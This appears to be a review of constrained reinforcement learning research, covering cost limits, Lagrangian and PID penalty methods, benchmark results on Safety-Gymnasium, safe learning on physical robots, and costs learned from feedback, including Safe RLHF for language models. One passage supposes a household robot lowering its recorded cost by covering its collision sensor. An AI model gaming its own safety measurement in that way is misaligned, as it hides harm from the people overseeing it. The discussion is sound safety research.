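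Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations of safety constraints and include a proof that the chance of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This holds because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Limiting average cost to 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most one episode in 100 contains an unsafe step. A limit of 25 doesn't restrict the chance of an unsafe step at all, because a probability can't exceed 1.

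With a limit of zero on average cost, the 2019 formalism can express the requirement that nothing unsafe ever happens. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if unsafe steps have probability zero.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. The agent tracks its remaining budget, and the cost of each step must not exceed what is left. With a budget of 25, a robot that has already had 25 unsafe steps may not have another. Sootla and colleagues' method, which adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, uses the same idea. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring a constraint to hold with probability one usually brings more safety and less reward, and that the right choice depends on the application.

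### Smoother Lagrangian training

Stooke and colleagues' remedy for the cost swings of the Lagrangian method, which Achiam includes in his dissertation, sets the penalty with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering for holding a quantity at a target:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The excess is the average cost minus the limit, and the designer chooses the three K values. The middle term alone gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. The first term responds to a violation immediately and fades as soon as the cost comes down. The last term can act before any violation. If the limit is 25 and the average cost climbs from 15 to 24, the ordinary method still lowers the penalty or leaves it at zero, while the last term with a K_D of 0.1 adds 0.9 to the penalty.

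In a Doggo task with a limit of 50, adding the first term removed most of the swings when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. A designer could choose K_I from a range spanning a factor of 1,000. In another Doggo task, the last term eliminated the overshoot. The limits for Doggo ranged from 50 to 200, much looser than the limit of 25 used in 2019, so these results do not show that the method solved the original quadruped tasks. Achiam also scored training by the cost above the limit, the type of measure that he and his co-authors had argued against in 2019. A low score means that breaches of the limit were few or small, but the agent may still have taken many unsafe steps.

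Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute these swings partly to the fall in the penalty once the policy is within the limit. For each action the policy proposes, their method searches nearby for one with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. They report far fewer violations and smaller swings on several benchmark tasks. But during training the robot still takes the actions that the policy proposes, so it can act unsafely while the policy improves.

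### Aiming for no unsafe steps

Recent work mostly uses Safety-Gymnasium, an extended version of Safety Gym that Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023 and maintain. Besides navigation, it has tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit.

*SB-TRPO* compares its algorithm with ten others, all given a cost limit of zero, on seven of these tasks. When CPO cannot meet the limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available at each update, 75% in the main experiments, and tries to raise the return within that requirement. *SB-TRPO* proves that, for small problems with exact calculations, this leads to zero cost and the highest return that any zero-cost policy can earn, provided such a policy exists.

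The results on the harder navigation tasks fall well short of that. These are averages over five seeds for the Point robot on the goal task with many hazards, after 20 million training steps:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

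CPO was the safest of these four but failed at the task. SB-TRPO offered a better compromise, yet almost a third of its episodes included a violation. Its average cost of 18 would have satisfied the 2019 limit of 25, even though the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. A limit on average cost would therefore have hidden the kind of episode that its critics worry about. On easier tasks, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations.

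Raising the limit from zero to 15 made the competing algorithms less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their return. On the harder tasks, it increased their return a little but made them clearly less safe.

All these figures describe the policy at the end of training. *SB-TRPO* explicitly excludes safe exploration and assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm. Ray and colleagues had proposed constraints because they expected that assumption to fail.

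The speed-limit tasks have proved easier. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy using two estimates. One predicts how close the policy will come to failure, and the other predicts future reward but caps it at the level of the first. An action that leads towards failure therefore gets a low reward estimate, however much reward it would earn. Their algorithm, JointSAC, had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode on each of 11 simulated control tasks, eight of them from Safety-Gymnasium, even with an adversary disturbing the robot. Each average covers 1,500 test episodes.

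The theory behind JointSAC guarantees safety at every step once learning has converged, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer strictly holds when neural networks approximate the two estimates. None of the 11 tasks involved navigation. The method needs a continuous measure of how far the robot is from danger and full knowledge of the robot's situation. Safety Gym's navigation tasks by default give only a yes-or-no cost and a coarse view of nearby objects, so JointSAC's near-zero costs may not carry over to them.

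### Safety while the robot learns

Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm in their survey has a proof of safety after training, during training, or both. CPO, the Lagrangian baselines and the PID version have neither. The action-correcting methods of Pham and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues have both, as does DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that limits average cost. An average limit is therefore compatible with safe learning, at least in small problems. MASE, which Wachi and others introduced in 2023, has proofs of near-optimal return and of a stricter form of safety, in which the cost stays below a threshold at every step with probability one.

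Another option is to train the robot entirely on recorded data. The robot takes no actions during training, so it can do no harm, but enough data must already exist.

The algorithms that protect a robot from its first trial need some other form of prior knowledge. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without any assumptions about how the robot's actions affect the world, nobody can certify even one policy as safe. Their algorithm starts from a rough model with a known bound on its error, and from at least one policy that is safe under every version of the world within that bound. It then works as follows:

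1. Draw many sample models, each a possible description of how the robot really behaves.
2. Find the policies whose expected cost stays below the limit, with a margin to spare, in every sample model.
3. Among those that would also teach the robot enough about what it does not yet know, choose the one with the highest predicted return.
4. Run it for one episode and use the new data to narrow down the models.
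5. Repeat until no safe policy would be informative enough, then keep the safe policy with the highest predicted return.

With enough samples, at least one of the models is very likely to be close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all the models is safe in reality. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot runs during learning and the final policy keep their expected cost within the limit. The final policy is also close to the best that the robot can reach by moving gradually from one safe policy to another.

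ActSafe, an earlier algorithm by Yarden As and colleagues, also plans cautiously with an uncertain model, but it explores for a set number of episodes before pursuing reward. Vignola and colleagues say that methods of this kind have to approximate the search for the worst plausible model, and so lose their theoretical guarantees. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, their own algorithm reached good performance sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of exploration.

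The new algorithm stayed within the limit in every training episode on that task and on a similar one with a pole on a cart. A version that relied only on the average model exceeded the limit. The team also tested a neural-network version on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The car started from a policy trained on recorded drives, then improved on it while staying within a limit on the energy lost in collisions. This is direct evidence of safe learning on a physical machine, but it covers only one car, one obstacle course and three runs, and the proof does not apply to the neural-network version.

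The proof's safety margin would also be hard to use on long tasks because it grows with the square of the episode length. In a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, it multiplies the remaining model error by a million, before other factors. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice than the theory requires.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues singled out learning with a model as a promising direction, because a robot with a model can predict a collision without crashing first. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee fixes the timing problem for robots that start with a good enough model, but it still limits only expected cost, so each policy may have a rare episode that goes far over the limit. They leave constraints that hold at every step to future work.

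## Whether separate cost functions make unsafe behaviour easier to specify

An agent that stays within every cost limit can still be unsafe if its cost functions omit a hazard or measure it badly. In Safety Gym, the simulator registers each time a robot touches a vase, so a cost for touching vases takes a few lines of code. The designer of a household robot has no ready-made list of hazards. If the designer writes a cost for collisions and forgets about gas taps, the robot can stay within its limit and still burn the house down. It might also lower its recorded cost by covering the sensor that detects collisions.

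Ray and colleagues themselves raise the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, is hard because a reward function can look right but be wrong. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward function, and usually cost functions too, and a designer can get any of them wrong. Many safety researchers try to avoid handwritten safety rules altogether, because people who write them forget some harms and accidentally encourage others.

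Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, since any technique that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and more reliably met. Dividing behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s narrows the possibilities a learning algorithm has to search. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads.

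They offered no experiment in support, and the example favours their case. Another of their applications is a program that answers questions about medical emergencies. There, the rule against misleading answers is almost the same as the task, so it is hard to see how separating the two would make either easier to specify.

### Specification or exploration

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, doubted that constraints had much to do with exploration. In an online discussion with Ray and with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, he treated them as part of the training objective, written in a slightly different form. On this view, choosing constraints mostly means specifying goals.

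Hubinger distinguished two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, an agent may look around a maze because that helps it finish the current run. Across episodes, it tries actions that may lower its current return so that later policies do better. Ordinary training encourages the first kind automatically, but designers have to add an incentive for the second, and that incentive can make the agent act in ways that hurt the current task. Hubinger would define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes, and constraints contribute to it only to the extent that they restrict what the agent tries.

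Shah pointed out that Safety Gym makes two separate proposals, to state objectives as rewards plus constraints and to count violations throughout training. Hubinger's objection applies only to the first, since a count over all of training does measure exploration across episodes.

Ray largely agreed with Hubinger but expected the distinctions to blur. He thought the two kinds of exploration would eventually merge, because people learn without episodes. He also expected a smooth range between accidents and acceptable behaviour. For example, a robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but designers also want to avoid movements that merely wear the arm out faster. A smooth range fits poorly with a sharp division into "do"s and "don't"s. A CMDP can give wear its own graded cost and limit, but the designer must then write another cost function and choose another limit.

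### Limits as rates

Shah's first proposal is easiest to test where a program can detect the unwanted behaviour. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested it in this way on video game characters, but did not address safety during training. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

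They first tried fixed penalties, with seven sizes for each rule, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, the agent looked at the marker enough under all seven penalties, and under many of them it also did the task well. With the lava rule added, two of 49 combinations produced a policy that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found one, but each new rule multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

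Their alternative restricts costs to yes-or-no events and averages them over steps, so a limit of 0.01 means the agent may be in lava on at most 1% of steps. The designer can choose this limit directly, whereas earlier researchers sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what cost totals were normal. The Lagrangian method then finds the weights.

This worked for each of five rules on its own. With all five at once, the agent obeyed every rule but never learned to reach the goal. To get it to do both, Roy and colleagues had to add a constraint that the agent succeed in 99% of episodes. This constraint works by pushing the agent through policies that break the rules on the way to better ones, which is harmless in a game but is what safe exploration is meant to prevent.

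The experiment supports constraints as a way to set trade-offs among known harms. It doesn't show that they help identify harms, because the game already records whether a character is standing in lava. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cost functions could again lead to unforeseen behaviour.

### Costs learned from judgements

Where no program can detect a harm, the cost function has to be learned from data. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learned costs from yes-or-no judgements of simulated robot runs. An evaluator watches a run and marks each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it, and every step gets its segment's label. Unsafe steps are therefore always labelled unsafe, but safe steps may get either label. The learned cost flags a step that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

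Any errors in the learned cost are on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost, provided the feedback covers every state. On Safety-Gymnasium's goal task with the Point robot and a cost limit of 40, their agents averaged a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost function had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.

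The evaluator, however, was a script that read the true cost function. On this task, the result shows that an algorithm can recover a cost function from error-free labels for every step. Chirra and colleagues say that human feedback would be noisier and that they have not yet tried it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used human judges to train a language model. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a judge with a single vote has to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues separated the two questions:

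1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones.
4. The Lagrangian method trains the language model to raise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit.

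Judges were more consistent when they assessed helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, against 62% when they gave one overall preference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. This is the best direct evidence that prohibitions are easier to learn when people state them separately, although the judges still disagreed about safety a third of the time.

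After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on a test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The constraint accounts for only part of the improvement, because from the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded to its training data. In a first-round comparison that isolates the method's effect better, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the Lagrangian method did, as judged by GPT-4.

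Learning the cost function from people weakens the critique but does not resolve it. A cost model trained and tested on data from all three rounds distinguished safe answers from harmful ones with 86% accuracy, and a limit on its scores does not prevent the harms it misses. Dai and colleagues also wanted the limit to hold for every answer, but found that hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. Because harmless answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in that average, which cannot happen in Safety Gym.

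### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later work has kept the separation and changed the constraint or the algorithm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that a model trained on separate preferences was more helpful and more harmless than one trained on single preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence.

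Roger Girgis, who had worked on the video-game study, brought its rate limits to large models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) starts from GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each by its distance above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Combining the reward and costs before dividing by the total's spread distorts the weights the designer intended. Each cost's effective weight becomes its multiplier times its own spread, divided by the total's spread, so raising one multiplier changes the influence of every other term. Constrained GRPO instead rescales the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

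In a driving test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to make progress and drive comfortably while following three rules: avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction. The target for each rule was 99% compliance. The results below are for real recorded scenes. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a violation.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
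|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Overall score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Best fixed weights tried | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Both constrained methods beat the alternatives overall but gave up some progress to do so. Neither reached 99% on collisions or on the drivable area, so a designer who specifies a rate cannot count on getting it. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so their results are weaker evidence against penalties than the 343 runs in the video game.

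Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as a constraint. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for a method without constraints, whose answers were half as long. They explain that correctness beyond the limit still has value, and that the limit stops the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity. The limit is a tuning device and does not rely on the 2019 argument that safety requirements have a natural saturation point.

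### Costs inferred from demonstrations

Cost functions can also be inferred from the behaviour of experts who already do a job safely. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of power networks, where human operators follow safety procedures that may not be written down. If experts never take an available action that would earn more reward, they are probably obeying a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this inference by repeatedly training an agent under the current guess at the constraint, then raising the cost of whatever the agent does that the experts do not.

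Hugessen and colleagues show that the constraint inside this loop is often unnecessary. A Lagrange multiplier only rescales a cost function, and an algorithm that can learn a cost function at any scale can learn the rescaled version directly. For a broad class of cost functions, the problem then reduces to ordinary reward inference, in which the algorithm learns a penalty to add to a known task reward. On five simulated robot tasks, their improved version of reward inference earned more reward before the first violation than a standard Lagrangian method, and by most measures it committed fewer violations. The two implementations also used different underlying learning algorithms, so they do not conclude that reward inference is always better.

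This result is consistent with only part of Ray and colleagues' position. The "don't"s are still separate from the task reward, but learning them does not require a constrained problem. The constraint becomes useful again when someone applies the learned cost to a new task, because the cost's scale may not suit the new rewards and a new multiplier has to correct it. Hugessen and colleagues argue that their costs would transfer in this way but did not test it.

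### Whether "don't"s carry over

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains the closest test of the 2019 conjecture. The paper takes constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot and applies them to a Point robot rewarded instead for moving in a circle, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Agents trained with the transferred constraints performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented all violations, but they were so restrictive that the agents earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint. Zero violations alone is therefore poor evidence of a successful transfer.

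Chirra and colleagues transferred a learned cost from Point to the four-legged Doggo on the same goal task, after removing information about the robot's own body. Doggo had a return of 1.20 and an average cost of 37 with the transferred cost, compared with 1.45 and 41 with the true one. Point's return on this task had been about 25, so Doggo achieved little with either.

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) used a real robot arm to study a rule against tilting a tray's load by more than 15 degrees. Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so their method attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. In simulated tests with new situations, including unfamiliar objects on the tray, its success rate was up to 72% higher than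 the next best method's.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a limit on such transfers. A careful driver avoids the trees and every other state outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which a crash can still be avoided. The demonstrations don't show which of the avoided states are collisions and which only lead to one, so the algorithm learns to forbid them all. The forbidden region therefore depends on the vehicle, and in simulations it was larger around the same obstacle when the demonstrations came from a sluggish car than from an agile one. A sluggish car can still use a constraint learned from an agile one if it plans further ahead, but a constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one needlessly cautious.

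The rule against striking a human is thus harder to transfer between robots than Ray and colleagues' example suggests, at least when the robots learn it from demonstrations. Their conjecture was about new tasks, though, and a robot's set of inevitable failures stays the same if its body does. Testing the conjecture would require comparing a transferred cost with a transferred reward across a range of tasks, which none of these experiments does.

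### Training outside the simulator

Ray and colleagues expected developers to move training into the real world, but little of this research has done so. Roy and colleagues trained characters on game maps, Chirra and colleagues used simulated robots with a simulated judge, and Girgis and colleagues scored their driving model on recorded and synthetic scenes. The exceptions are Jang and colleagues' robot arm and Vignola and colleagues' remote-controlled race car, and both are small demonstrations.

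Language models fit the forecast differently, because Dai and colleagues had no simulator of human judgement and needed real people to read what the half-trained model wrote. The constraint limited the average harmfulness of the model's answers, but the crowdworkers who labelled answers for the cost model still had to read harmful ones. The project offered them regular in-person meetings to ease the strain of the work.
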